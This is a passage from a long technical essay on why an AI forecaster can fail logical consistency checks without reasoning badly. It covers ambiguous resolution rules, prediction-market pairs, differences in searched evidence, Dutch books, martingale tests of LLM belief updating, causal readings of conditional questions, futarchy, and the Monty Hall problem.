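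Annulments matter more for ranges. Fluri and colleagues describe a hypothetical model that expects the 100-meter record to be between 9.50 and 9.55 seconds by 2025 and between 9.45 and 9.58 by 2030. They call this inconsistent because the upper end of the range shouldn't rise. But if the forecaster leaves only a 1% chance of a time above the range, a 2% chance of an annulment could justify raising the upper end. Their actual test used medians of the model's answers, so it avoided this problem.

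### What happens when the outcome is unclear

Many questions include a default rule for doubtful cases. The Russian Moon question resolves no "in the case of ambiguity or lack of clear public information" unless an official body confirms the mission's success. The forecaster therefore has to estimate the chance that both the mission succeeds and the evidence is good enough.

Suppose a forecaster sees a 0.45 chance that the evidence will clearly show an event happened, a 0.43 chance that it will clearly show the event didn't happen, and a 0.12 chance that it will be unclear. The right answer to each question depends on how that question resolves by default when the evidence is unclear.

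| Rule for unclear evidence | Event happens | Event does not happen | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both questions resolve no | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.88 |
| The first resolves no, the second yes | 0.45 | 0.55 | 1 |
| Both questions resolve yes | 0.57 | 0.55 | 1.12 |

Only the middle row is a real negation. A language model can easily produce the first row by reversing the main condition and copying the sentence about ambiguity unchanged. Neither question then resolves yes in the unclear case, as with the withdrawn bill in the previous section. The answers in the first and third rows each have an arbitrage score of 0.015, so the check would flag a forecaster who had read the rules correctly.

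The list of acceptable evidence can also affect the probability of a yes. One question in Paleka and colleagues' paper asks whether the United Kingdom will deploy an AI-powered surveillance system with live facial recognition by 2025. Without a government announcement, it accepts reports from at least three major news organizations, such as the BBC, *The Guardian* and Reuters. A reviewer asked for a more precise list, and the revised version names six organizations. Though it reads like a clarification, the revision makes a yes slightly less likely, because a report by the Associated Press could have counted under the first version but not under the second.

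If a question resolves to no when information is missing, scoring can undo that rule by discarding the question. Paleka and colleagues used a language model with web search to settle 4,762 questions based on news articles, and discarded 2,095 of them because the model couldn't find an answer or disagreed with the answer from the source article. Some of these questions probably had such a rule. A forecaster who followed it would lower its probability to allow for missing information, but scoring would exclude the cases that justified the lower probability.

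### Judging questions by their titles

The largest test of whether a language model can tell which questions are logically related used prediction markets. Saguillo and colleagues looked for pairs of Polymarket markets in which a group of outcomes in one had to resolve the same way as a group in the other. For example, a Democrat wins Georgia in one market exactly when one of the Democratic winning margins in the other comes true. If the prices of the two groups differ, a trader can profit by buying the cheaper group and betting against the other.

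The researchers gave a DeepSeek model all 46,360 pairs of markets tied to the US elections of November 2024 and asked which combinations of answers were possible. The model labeled 1,576 pairs as dependent. A program then tested whether each of these pairs contained groups that had to match, and 374 did. The researchers checked these by hand and accepted 13, or 3.5%.

The prompt included the text of each question but not its full rules. The model confused the popular vote with the electoral college, and Senate races with House races. It also linked whether a Democrat would win Montana to whether Kamala Harris would flip a state that Trump had won in 2020. The researchers point out that "Democrat" need not have meant Harris, since the party could have ended up with another candidate.

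Some questions were unclear even to a careful reader. Eight markets contributed to 1,469 pairs for which the model gave unusable answers. One market, on which state Trump would win "by the largest margin", didn't name the opponent. Another split the possible margins in Iowa into ranges that shared an endpoint, so a margin of exactly 4% fit two answers.

The hand check may also have missed an error. One of the 13 accepted pairs combines a market on which party would win New York with one on whether New York would "move right". People usually say a state moves right if the Republicans do better than last time, even if they lose. New York moved right in this sense in 2024, when it voted Democratic by a smaller margin than in 2020. The pair is valid only if the second market's rules defined moving right as a Republican win.

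Outside the election group, the model found one dependent pair among 2,267, and its two questions are almost opposites. One market included "less than 16 named storms" and the other "more than 14 named storms". Both are true if there are exactly 15. A forecaster who gives 15 storms an 8% chance should give the two questions probabilities that add up to 1.08.

Question pairs with mismatched rules account for a growing share of flags as forecasters improve. Suppose 20 of a tester's 1,000 pairs have mismatched rules and always trigger a flag. If the forecaster fails 30% of the other 980, the mismatched pairs make up 20 of 314 flags, or about 6%. If it fails only 1%, they make up about two-thirds. According to FutureSearch's *The best forecasters agree with themselves*, leading AI agents now rarely fail simple logical checks outright. Yuan and colleagues found large gaps in GPT-5.1's forecasts,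 so this isn't true of every system. But when one of the best systems is flagged, a tester should read the rules before concluding that its forecasts are incoherent.

### Markets that settle the same event differently

Money can depend on resolution rules, as it did in the prediction markets on *Time*'s Person of the Year. Kalshi's terms could count a member of a winning group, while Polymarket's did not. A forecaster could therefore have given Jensen Huang a higher probability on Kalshi than on Polymarket without contradicting itself.

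The probability that a question resolves "yes" also depends on who decides the outcome. On Polymarket, someone proposes a resolution, which becomes final if nobody disputes it in time. If someone does, holders of a cryptocurrency called UMA vote on the answer. Saguillo and colleagues warn that the result can differ from what actually happened, and that a few large holders can sway the vote. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 0.70 chance, but expects the voters to reject a true "yes" one time in ten and never to accept a false one. The right price for a "yes" ticket is then 0.63. A tester who compared that price with a forecast of the event itself would find a seven-point discrepancy even though the forecaster had made no error.

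*Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price* (2026) found that large price differences between platforms persist even in busy markets where everyone has the same information. The paper attributes these differences to the lack of a shared, machine-checkable way to establish that two markets are about the same event.

Suppose a "yes" ticket costs 0.40 on one platform and a "no" ticket on a similar question costs 0.50 on another. A trader who buys both pays 0.90 and collects 1 if the two platforms settle the event the same way. If the first platform settles on no and the second on yes, both tickets lose. A 10% chance of this reduces the expected profit to zero, unless the opposite split, in which both tickets win, is also possible.

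Even without that risk, the trader may have to wait years for the money. A profit of 0.10 on 0.90 is 11%, but over four years that is only about 2.7% a year. *Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price* makes the same point about tied-up capital. A price difference can therefore persist either because the rules differ or because correcting a mistake pays too little. The paper calls the claims it compares economically equivalent, but if their rules could lead to different settlements, some of the price difference may be justified.

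## Answers that rest on different information

Two forecasts can conflict even when the questions cover every outcome and share the same rules, because the forecaster may have had different information when it answered each question. This happens most easily when it searches the web separately for each one.

### Searches that find different articles

Suppose a forecaster starts with a probability of 0.5 that a rail union will strike in March. One copy is asked "Will the union strike in March?" It finds a report that the union has booked picket marshals, and judges that such a report would be three times as likely with a strike coming as without one. Its odds rise from 1:1 to 3:1, so it answers 0.75. Another copy is asked "Will March pass without a strike by the union?" It searches with different words, finds nothing relevant and answers 0.5. The answers add up to 1.25, and the arbitrage metric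 is 0.069, about seven times its threshold. Yet each copy drew the right conclusion from what it had read.

The answer of 0.5 is right only if the second search had no chance of finding the report. Otherwise, finding nothing is itself evidence. Suppose a search finds such a report 60% of the time when a strike is coming and 20% when it isn't. The chance of finding nothing is then 0.4 if a strike is coming and 0.8 if not, which halves the odds of a strike. The second copy should give a strike 1/3 and no strike 2/3. The sum is then 1.42, so better reasoning by the second copy makes the violation larger.

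These gaps should cancel out over many pairs. In the example, a search finds the report 40% of the time, so the average answer to the original question is 0.4 × 0.75 + 0.6 × 1/3 = 0.5. The average answer to its negation is also 0.5. Luck in searching can push a single sum well above or below 1, but it can't push the average sum above 1 if the forecaster correctly accounts for how its searches work.

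That allowance matters because a search about strikes turns up articles about strikes, whether or not one is coming. *The Corroboration Illusion* (2026) includes a forecasting prompt with the warning that coverage of a possibility "is not evidence that it will happen". Taken literally, the warning is too strong, since journalists write more about strikes that look likely. But a forecaster that ignored how the search selects articles would find support for whatever each question described, and its sums would be too high on average.

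The GPT-5.1 forecaster that Yuan and colleagues tested could read only articles published before each question's release. It therefore had roughly the same archive available for related questions, but it ran a separate search for each query.

Differences in evidence probably explain part of this forecaster's inconsistency. Yuan and colleagues trained a second model to revise each set of related forecasts. When it read the reasoning behind every answer, including the evidence the searches had collected, the Brier score fell by 9.3%, from 0.152 to 0.138. When it saw only the forecasts, the score fell by 2.67%. The reasoning evidently contained useful information that the forecasts did not, though some of the gain may have come from spotting bad arguments rather than from combining evidence from different articles.

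Copies can also differ in how much they read before they answer. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) recorded an AI agent's forecasts at intervals during its research. On 229 ForecastBench questions, one version's average Brier score improved from 0.200 at the first recording to 0.160 at the last, with little change over the final quarter of the research. In one case, the agent found out in a later search that the resolution rule counted only events "after market creation", and also found out when the market had opened. Two copies that stopped at different points could therefore have different information about the rules as well as the news.

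*Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) found that recent news improved some forecasts and made others worse, for example when models put too much weight on rumors or on the latest events. A discrepancy between forecasts based on different articles is therefore justified only if the forecaster drew sensible conclusions from each set of articles.

### Betting against two people at once

The philosopher David Christensen argued in 1991 that a sure loss need not show that anyone is irrational. *Nonrational Belief Paradoxes as Byzantine Failures* (Miller, 2022) discusses one of his examples, in which a couple disagree about the weather. Suppose the husband gives a dry weekend a 0.75 chance and the wife gives it 0.50. A bookmaker sells the husband a 75-cent ticket that pays $1 if the weekend is dry, and buys an identical ticket from the wife for 50 cents. The payouts cancel, so the bookmaker keeps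 25 cents whatever the weather.

Spouses can disagree without either being irrational, since they may have started from different assumptions. Christensen concluded that a Dutch book made from bets with two people reveals no fault in either. He extended the argument to one person at two times, because the bets have the same structure.

A skeptic could suspect that one member of the couple is reasoning badly, but Bovens and Rabinowicz (2011), in *Bets on Hats*, describe a group in which everyone reasons correctly. Three people share a purse, and each puts on a hat in the dark. A fair coin toss determines whether each hat is black or white. The hats differ in color in six of the eight possible combinations, so everyone assigns a probability of 3/4 to the hats not all being the same color. When the lights go on, each person sees the other two hats but not their own. At least one person must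 see two matching hats, and that person's probability falls to 1/2.

A bookmaker can apparently exploit this. Before the lights go on, the bookmaker charges the group $3 for a ticket that pays $4 if the hats are not all the same color. Afterwards, the bookmaker buys an identical ticket for $2 from someone who sees two matching hats. The bookmaker is guaranteed a $1 profit, even though everyone began with the same beliefs and updated them correctly.

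Bovens and Rabinowicz then show why the scheme can fail. Suppose Alice sees two matching hats and expects anyone else who sees two matching hats to offer to sell. If the hats are not all the same color, she is the only seller, and her sale costs the group $2. If they are all the same color, the other two also see matching hats and will offer to sell whether or not she does. Her offer makes a difference only when it does harm, so she should not sell at a price that matches her probability of 1/2, even though that probability is correct.

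A commercial forecasting system usually can't decline to answer a customer. Miller observes that Christensen's couple do lose money if they have a joint bank account, and a company that sells many copies of a model as one forecaster is in the same position. If a bookmaker used the strike forecaster to set its prices, it would pay 1.25 for two tickets that together return exactly 1, losing 0.25 even though each answer is justified. The company should fix this by giving every copy the same articles.

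Miller compares people who disagree to computer processors that report different values for the same quantity. Engineers guard against faulty processors by adding more processors and a procedure for reaching agreement. That remedy doesn't suit the two copies of the strike forecaster, because neither is faulty. If nine out of ten copies had missed the report about picket marshals, a majority vote would reject the answer based on the best evidence.

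A tester also has to decide which answers count as coming from one forecaster. A model that plays a cautious insurer in one query and an excited startup founder in another resembles Christensen's couple. This is a reason to follow Andrews and keep to one role per batch. Within one role, Andrews still counts a violation caused only by the tester rewording the problem. Fixing the role doesn't control what a model reads when it searches, so the tester has to control that separately.

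### Forecasts made at different times

A forecast should change when relevant news arrives, but the forecaster should not be able to predict the direction and size of the change on average. Suppose that on Monday a forecaster gives a new drug a 0.60 chance of approval. An expert committee will vote on Wednesday. The forecaster thinks there is a 0.70 chance of a favorable vote, which would raise its forecast to 0.75, and a 0.30 chance of an unfavorable one, which would lower it to 0.25. The average of the possible new forecasts is

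0.70 × 0.75 + 0.30 × 0.25 = 0.60,

the same as Monday's forecast. This is the expected-evidence rule from the list of ten checks, applied to forecasts that the model will actually make later. If the average were 0.66, the forecaster would already have reason to expect its number to rise, and should raise it on Monday.

If the vote is favorable, a tester who asks on Monday whether the regulator will approve the drug gets 0.60, and one who asks on Thursday whether it will not gets 0.25. The two answers add up to 0.85, and their arbitrage metric of 0.026 would get them flagged, but no trader had a guaranteed profit. Someone who bought an approval ticket for 0.60 on Monday could sell it for 0.75 on Thursday, but would have lost 0.35 if the vote had gone the other way.

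Mathematicians call a sequence a martingale if its expected next value always equals its current one. The expected change is zero, but a fall may still be much more likely than a rise. Suppose a forecaster gives a 0.10 chance to a large earthquake in a certain region within ten weeks, including a 0.01 chance in the first week. If that week is quiet, the probability should fall to 0.09 / 0.99 = 0.091. There is a 99% chance of this small fall and a 1% chance of a jump to 1, and

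0.99 × 0.091 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.10.

The test has to include the questions that resolved early, because a tester who followed only the questions still open would see the forecasts drift down week after week and might wrongly call this a violation.

### Trusting one's future forecasts

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen turned this idea into a principle he called Reflection in 1984. If X is an event and r is a probability that the forecaster might later give it, then

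P_now(X | P_later(X) = r) = r.

The forecaster's current probability for X, conditional on later giving X a probability of 0.50, should also be 0.50. Bovens and Rabinowicz present a version of van Fraassen's argument for this principle. The argument shows how a trader can exploit someone who breaks it.

Suppose that on Monday a forecaster sees a 0.40 chance that by Friday it will rate a merger at 0.50 or lower. Yet it gives the merger a 0.70 chance on the supposition that this happens. On Monday the trader sells it two tickets:

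- For 0.70, a ticket that pays 1 if the merger happens, with a refund if Friday's forecast is above 0.50.
- For 0.08, a ticket that pays 0.20 if Friday's forecast is 0.50 or lower. The price is fair because 0.40 × 0.20 = 0.08.

If Friday's forecast is above 0.50, the trader refunds the 0.70 and keeps the 0.08. If it is 0.50 or lower, the forecaster will sell a merger ticket for 0.50. The trader buys it to cancel the one sold for 0.70, gaining 0.20. That gain covers the payout on the second ticket, so the trader again keeps 0.08.

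Even so, Reflection has well-known exceptions. Someone who learns that their drink contained a mind-altering drug should not adopt the opinions they expect to hold an hour later. The philosopher William Talbott pointed out that ordinary forgetting also violates the principle. A person who is certain today what they ate for breakfast knows they won't be certain in a year. That is no reason to be less certain now, although a bookmaker who traded with them on both dates could profit.

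Philosophers disagree about how these exceptions affect the betting argument. Rescorla (2016), in *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books*, explains that a similar argument supports the standard rule for updating on evidence. Some philosophers have concluded that something must be wrong with betting arguments that involve bets made at different times. Rachael Briggs proposed a test to separate the good arguments from the bad, but *Diachronic Dutch book arguments* objects that her test sets too high a standard for coherence. Miller keeps Reflection as a standard for ideal reasoners and treats forgetting as a fault, but accepts that no human meets the standard.

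For AI forecasters, the exception for lost information is probably the most important. Bovens and Rabinowicz explain that people normally have good reason to trust their future selves because those selves will know everything they know now, and perhaps more. A search-based system that starts afresh on Friday may miss evidence it found on Monday. If its forecast of a strike falls from 0.75 to 0.50 because it missed Monday's report, the fall comes from lost information rather than news, and there was no reason to lower Monday's forecast in anticipation. A tester can therefore require changes to average zero only if the system retains its earlier evidence.

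### Tests of the martingale property in language models

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, tested whether a model's starting belief predicts how its belief will change as it reasons. They fitted a straight line,

change in belief = β₁ × starting belief + β₀ + error,

and used the slope β₁ as the score. It should be zero. A positive slope means that beliefs tend to move further in the direction they already lean, which the researchers call entrenchment. With a slope of 0.1, for instance, a belief that starts at 0.8 changes by 0.06 more, on average, than one that starts at 0.2.

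They tested six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, on forecasting questions, debates from an online forum and decisions about academic papers. Another model, usually GPT-4o, rated the belief expressed at each step of the reasoning. When the models reasoned step by step, the slope was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, prompt and subject. It averaged 0.037 per step for forecasting and 0.103 for the forum debates. When two copies of a model debated forecasting questions instead, none of the 18 slopes differed clearly from zero.

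Random errors in the ratings would push the slopes below zero, because a first rating that is too high by chance is usually followed by a lower one, so they would not explain the positive slopes. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), which applies the same test to AI agents that learn from experiments, corrects for such errors by using each agent's earlier beliefs. Writing style could explain some of the positive slopes. A model that opens with cautious language and ends with a firm conclusion would seem to become more entrenched even if its belief had not changed.

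The biochemical study also uses a test from the economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin, which compares how far beliefs move with how much uncertainty they remove. Uncertainty here is p(1 − p), which is largest at 0.5 and zero when the forecaster is sure. In the drug example, it is 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.24 on Monday and 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875 after either vote, a fall of 0.0525. The expected squared movement is

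0.70 × 0.15² + 0.30 × 0.35² = 0.0525.

A coherent forecaster's movement should equal its reduction in uncertainty on average. A forecaster that swings between 0.3 and 0.7 all month without settling has moved far more than its reduction in uncertainty justifies.

Both tests need many questions about different subjects. If 50 of 100 questions concern the same war, a surprise ceasefire will shift those 50 forecasts together, and reasonable updates may look like bias.

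He et al. studied reasoning rather than the arrival of news. *Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) describes EvolveCast, a study closer to ordinary forecasting. Models made forecasts before and after seeing a news item, for 1,613 pairs of questions and news items, and the study used human forecasts on Metaculus at the same two times as a reference. It concluded that models tend to change their forecasts too little. Jhang points out that EvolveCast's main results don't directly compare the size of the models' changes with that of the humans'.

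A model's probabilities can also drift without new information. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly with its previous answers in context. Those answers added no new facts, so the average probability of each option should have stayed the same, but it shifted during roughly the first five answers and then settled. Showing the model five independently drawn answers at the start removed most of the shift. Kim and colleagues note that a stable average is necessary but not sufficient for a martingale. A tester who repeats a question within one conversation should still expect earlier answers to influence later ones, and can avoid this by starting a new session.

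### When the question itself is evidence

Even a forecaster that can't search learns one thing from each query, which is that somebody asked it. Suppose 2% of small banks fail in a given year, and people ask the forecaster about 20% of the banks that will fail but only 2% of those that won't. If the forecaster knows nothing else about a bank, the question alone should raise its probability of failure from 0.02 to

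(0.02 × 0.20) / (0.02 × 0.20 + 0.98 × 0.02) = 0.17.

A question can itself give the forecaster information. A user who asks whether a bank's shares will fall by at least 10% may be idly curious, while one who asks about a fall of at least 50% may have heard bad news about the bank. A forecaster that gets these questions in separate sessions could reasonably give the larger fall a higher probability. That breaks the consequence rule, because any fall of at least 50% is also a fall of at least 10%. The same answers would be an error if the forecaster saw both questions together.

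Psychologists have debated a similar explanation for the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging two things together to be more likely than one of them alone. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cared about social justice. Eighty-five percent of them ranked "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" as more probable than "bank teller".

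In *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003), the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann suggested that people may treat such statements as reports from a source that could be unreliable. A longer report can then deserve more belief than a shorter one. For example, suppose a minister has a 0.10 chance of resigning and a 0.09 chance of resigning and being replaced by her deputy. Each of two informants has a 0.5 chance of being reliable. A reliable informant always answers truthfully, while an unreliable one says yes to any question 40% of the time, regardless of the facts.

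A journalist asks the first informant only whether the minister will resign, and the answer is yes. The chance of that answer is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7 if she will resign and 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 if she won't. The probability that she will resign is now

(0.10 × 0.7) / (0.10 × 0.7 + 0.90 × 0.2) = 0.28.

The journalist asks the second informant whether she will resign and whether her deputy will replace her, and the answer to both is yes. An unreliable informant says yes twice only 16% of the time. The chance of two yeses is therefore 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.58 if both things will happen and 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.08 otherwise. The probability of both is

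(0.09 × 0.58) / (0.09 × 0.58 + 0.91 × 0.08) = 0.42.

The longer claim is rightly more credible. Its second half was almost certain to be true if the first was, so adding it barely lowered the claim's probability, but it gave an unreliable informant another chance to make a mistake. If the deputy had been only 50% likely to get the job, the result would have been just under 0.28, and the longer claim would no longer have been more credible.

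The figures of 0.28 and 0.42 would break the conjunction rule only if one person held both on the same evidence. Here the evidence differs, and anyone who has heard only the second informant should also give the resignation by itself a probability of at least 0.42.

Experiments give little support to this as an explanation of what people do. The psychologists Andreas Jarvstad and Ulrike Hahn tested it in *Source Reliability and the Conjunction Fallacy* (2011). People did judge how reliable a source was from how plausible its statements were, as the model assumes. But the results did not support the model's predictions that adding statements to the standard problems would change how often people commit the fallacy, or that people would commit it more often when the source is reliable.

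Language models respond to how information reaches them. Jhang gave models a short description of a scene and a hypothesis about it, then added one sentence that made the hypothesis more or less likely. The sentence began with either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that". In 13 of 15 set-ups, the models moved less in response to the "Someone said that" version, by 2.0 to 8.9 percentage points. Discounting hearsay is sensible, so two forecasts can justifiably differ if one prompt states a fact and the other attributes it to an unnamed person. But in many set-ups, the "Someone said that" wording also made models more likely to move in the wrong direction, which simple discounting doesn't explain.

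The source-reliability account justifies a model's failure on a conjunction check in only a few cases at best. A question asserts nothing, so it should usually be weaker evidence than an informant's yes. In most consistency tests, a program also writes the combined question by rule, so the extra detail reflects no inside knowledge. A forecaster with this information has no reason to assign the longer question a higher probability.

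A mistaken belief about where questions come from can also distort a negation check. Questions written directly from news articles mostly resolve yes, as Paleka and colleagues note. A forecaster that learned this pattern might answer 0.8 to such a question. If it also answered 0.8 to a program-written negation, the two answers would sum to 1.6, although exactly one question in each pair resolves yes. The forecaster would be wrongly applying to the negations a pattern that holds only for the original questions.

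Sometimes the tester's prompt causes the mistake. The prompt from *The Corroboration Illusion* also tells the model that "most forecasting questions of this kind resolve NO". If a tester used this prompt for both a question and its negation, a model with no other information might answer 0.4 to each. The model would have followed the prompt, but the prompt's claim can't be true of both questions.

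Remarks that a tester repeats in every query, such as Andrews and Sarkar's note about a phone battery, can't justify incoherent answers, because they give the forecaster the same information each time. A partial exception is their note about the user's gut feeling that "the probability is around 70%", which was worded the same way in every query but referred to whichever event that query asked about. In one session the user in effect gave a 70% probability to the stock rising, and in another, 70% to it not rising. A forecaster that gave the user's hunch a little weight could justifiably answer 0.51 to both questions, but not 0.65, because the user admitted in the same note to not knowing much about forecasting.

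## Conditional questions, and forecasts that affect their own outcome

A forecaster can fail a conditional check even when all its answers are based on the same information, because "If P, will Q happen?" is ambiguous. The conditional rule, F(P) × F(Q given P) = F(P and Q), assumes that the answer is the probability of Q among the possible futures in which P happens. But people who ask such a question often want to know what P would cause.

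Suppose a central bank will cut interest rates next month if and only if the economy is weak. A forecaster gives a weak economy, and therefore a cut, a probability of 0.4. After a cut, a weak economy would still have a 0.5 chance of falling into recession, and a strong economy would have no chance. The forecaster gives a probability of 0.5 to a recession given a cut, and 0.20 to a cut followed by a recession. These forecasts pass the check because 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20.

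Suppose someone forced the bank to cut rates whatever the state of the economy. The probability of a recession would then be 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.2. If a forecaster interprets the question causally and answers 0.2, the product becomes 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 instead of 0.20. The arbitrage metric is 0.031, about three times its threshold, even though 0.2 is the right answer to the causal question.

The two readings can even lead to opposite decisions. If a weak economy without a cut would fall into recession 70% of the time, then forbidding a cut would make the probability of recession 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28. Allowing a cut therefore lowers the risk from 0.28 to 0.20. But the conditional probabilities of recession are 0.5 given a cut and 0 given no cut, because the bank leaves rates alone only when the economy is strong. Someone who mistook these probabilities for the effects of the bank's decision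 would oppose a helpful cut.

### Two ways of supposing

Statisticians write P(recession | cut) for the first reading and P(recession | do(cut)) for the second, where "do" means that someone imposes the cut from outside. Philosophers make a similar distinction between two ways of supposing. *Subjunctive conditional probability* illustrates it with *Hamlet*. If Shakespeare didn't write the play, someone else probably did, but if he hadn't written it, probably nobody would have.

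Gebharter (2026) offers a causal account of both kinds of supposition. The usual rule for the first is conditioning, which deletes the futures without a cut and scales up the probabilities of the rest. The usual rule for the second is imaging, which moves the probability of each future without a cut to the most similar future with one.

| Possible future | Forecast | Given a cut | If someone imposed a cut |
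|---|---|---|---|
| Weak economy, cut, recession | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Weak economy, cut, no recession | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Strong economy, no cut, no recession | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| Strong economy, cut, no recession | 0 | 0 | 0.60 |

Causal readings probably explain few of the violations of Bayes' rule that Fluri and colleagues found in GPT-4, because they chose pairs of events with no obvious causal relation. If neither event affects the other, making B happen leaves the probability of A unchanged, and vice versa. A forecaster who read both conditional questions causally would then answer P(A) and P(B). Both products would equal P(A) × P(B), so the forecaster would pass the check.

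Forecasters are more likely to read the conditional questions of Paleka and colleagues as causal ones, because the filter favors pairs that suggest cause and effect, such as a Trump victory and strong economic growth. Some of the flagged answers may have been sensible answers to the causal question. But violations of the conditional rule were also among the best indicators of poor accuracy, which would be surprising if most of the flagged answers were right.

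### Conditional markets as guides to decisions

The difference between the readings matters most when someone wants to act on the answer. Suppose Tesla's board is considering firing Elon Musk. It could open one betting market on the share price in six months, with all bets void unless it fires him, and a second with all bets void unless he stays. If the forecast is higher in the first market, the board should apparently fire him. The economist Robin Hanson proposed making decisions this way and called the system futarchy.

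In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, the blogger Dynomight objects that such prices are conditional probabilities and don't measure effects. Traders might think Musk is a slightly bad chief executive but have also heard a rumor that the chair of the board wants to ruin him. If she fired him, the rumor would look true, and traders would expect her to do other things that hurt the company. The price conditional on firing him could then be lower than the price conditional on keeping him, even though the firing itself would help.

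Dynomight argues that letting the market make the decision doesn't solve the problem. Suppose an organizer takes bets on two coins, but will flip only the coin with the higher price and void all bets on the other. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B always lands the same way, and there is a 59% chance that it always lands heads.

Suppose traders will learn before betting closes whether coin B always lands heads or always lands tails. If it always lands heads, they will bid up its price, the organizer will flip it, and a ticket on B will pay 1. If it always lands tails, its price will collapse and ticket holders will get refunds. A ticket on B is therefore worth almost 1, although B is less likely than A to land heads. *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate* reports that coin B's price rose to about 90% when a user ran this market on Manifold.

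A price near 1 for coin B would pass the conditional check, because the organizer flips B with probability 0.59, B is then certain to land heads, and the probability of both is 0.59. A forecaster who answered 0.59 to "If the organizer flips coin B, will it land heads?" would give someone choosing between the coins the number they need. But that forecaster would fail the check with a score of 0.061, because the product would be 0.59 × 0.59 = 0.35 rather than 0.59.

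In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson agrees that the prices in this market are badly biased. He attributes the bias to new information that comes out after traders set prices but before someone decides. He proposes announcing the timing of a decision just before it happens and letting people with inside information trade, so that the prices reflect all the information used in the decision.

Dynomight had also described a version in which nobody knows when the decision will come. Each day there is a 1 in 30 chance that the market closes at once, and a 1 in 30 chance that the organizer reveals what kind of coin B is. Either event is equally likely to come first. If the market closes first, B is the coin with the higher price, and a ticket on it wins with probability 0.59. If the reveal comes first, the ticket pays 1 with probability 0.59, and otherwise the buyer gets a refund of the price q.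 The fair price satisfies

q = ½ × 0.59 + ½ × (0.59 + 0.41q),

which gives q = 0.74. This is above coin A's 0.60, so a market that closed before the reveal would choose the worse coin. Hanson would instead hold a separate decision on each possible day, with waiting as a third option.

Both sides therefore accept that conditional prices can mislead, but they disagree about how easily an organization can prevent it. Hanson's conditions seem achievable for a scheduled board vote but are much harder to meet for a question like "If war breaks out by 2030, will oil prices double?", where nobody controls the timing or knows everything that might lead to war.

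Random decisions solve the problem more reliably. *Decision Selection Bias*, another of Hanson's posts, describes a hypothetical organization that rolls two dice and, if both show a one, flips a coin to choose the policy. If bets count only when the coin decides, their prices measure the policies' effects, because a coin flip reveals nothing about the economy or anyone's motives. But each policy has only a 1 in 72 chance of being chosen this way, so nearly all the bets would be void.

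*The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) summarizes a related 2014 result by Chen and colleagues. Forecasters who advise on a decision have an incentive to be honest if the decision maker gives every option some chance of being chosen and divides each score by the chance that the chosen option had. If an option with a 1% chance is chosen, the score for its forecast is multiplied by 100.

Hanson also suggests a cheaper method, randomly rejecting about 5% of the proposals that the organization would otherwise accept. He expects this to give good estimates of what happens without a proposal. A reader correctly objected that the bets would have to count only when the rejection was random. If the organization would otherwise accept 60 out of 100 proposals, it would reject 3 of those at random and the other 40 for its usual reasons, so prices conditional on rejection would still mostly reflect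 those 40.

### Being told something and supposing it

A tester can also change the meaning of a conditional question by presenting the condition as news, as the Monty Hall puzzle shows. A car is equally likely to be behind any of three doors, with goats behind the other two. A contestant picks door 1. The host, who knows where the car is, then opens door 3 and reveals a goat.

The car is behind door 1 in half the cases where it is not behind door 3, so conditioning on that fact alone gives 1/2. But the host's choice carries more information. He never opens the contestant's door or the one with the car. If the car is behind door 2, he has to open door 3. If it is behind door 1, he can open either of the others, and opens door 3 with some probability h. The probability that the car is behind door 1 is therefore

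(1/3 × h) / (1/3 × h + 1/3 × 1) = h / (1 + h).

If he chooses at random, h is 1/2 and the answer is 1/3, so the contestant should switch to door 2. If he opens door 3 whenever he can, the answer is 1/2. If he avoids door 3 whenever he can, it is 0.

In *Updating Probabilities* (2003), Grünwald and Halpern explain that being told a fact can carry more information than the fact itself. The extra information depends on the protocol, the rule for what the speaker would say in each situation. Conditioning on the fact alone works only if every situation that fits the message was equally likely to produce it. This condition fails in the Monty Hall problem. If the contestant picks door 1 and the host chooses at random when he can open either of the other doors, he opens door 3 with probability 1/2 if the car is behind door 1 and with probability 1 if it is behind door 2. Grünwald and Halpern show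 that the condition rarely holds. *Robust Probability Updating* (2015) proposes separate rules for when the listener doesn't know the protocol, which is often the case.

This can make a correct forecaster fail a conditional check. Let P be "the car is not behind door 3" and Q be "the car is behind door 1". The forecaster gives 2/3 to P and 1/3 to P and Q together. The tester then asks for the conditional probability by writing, "The host has opened door 3 and shown a goat. Is the car behind door 1?" The forecaster correctly answers 1/3, so the product is 2/9 rather than the required 1/3, and the metric is 0.016. The check would pass if the tester used "the host opens door 3" as the condition throughout. That condition has probability 1/2, and 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6, which is the probability that he opens door 3 and the car is behind door 1.

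The same thing can happen with real forecasts. Suppose a tester wants the probability that a bank fails given that regulators are not investigating it, and opens the prompt with "The regulator has announced that it is not investigating the bank." The absence of an investigation makes failure slightly less likely. But regulators seldom announce this about banks that nobody is worried about, so a forecaster could reasonably raise its estimate of the probability that the bank fails.

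Whatever the protocol, the answers to some conditional questions change once the forecaster learns that the condition is true. Willer (2010), in *New surprises for the Ramsey test*, discusses the sentence "If Sally is deceiving, I do not believe it." A friend who trusts Sally can accept this sentence, but would stop trusting her on learning of the deception. Similarly, a forecaster might think that if a bank is secretly hiding losses, its own next forecast will still put the risk of failure below 5%. If the tester announces the hidden losses in the prompt, the forecaster will raise its estimate, so it should answer no when asked whether that forecast will be below 5%.

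### Conditions that will probably not be met

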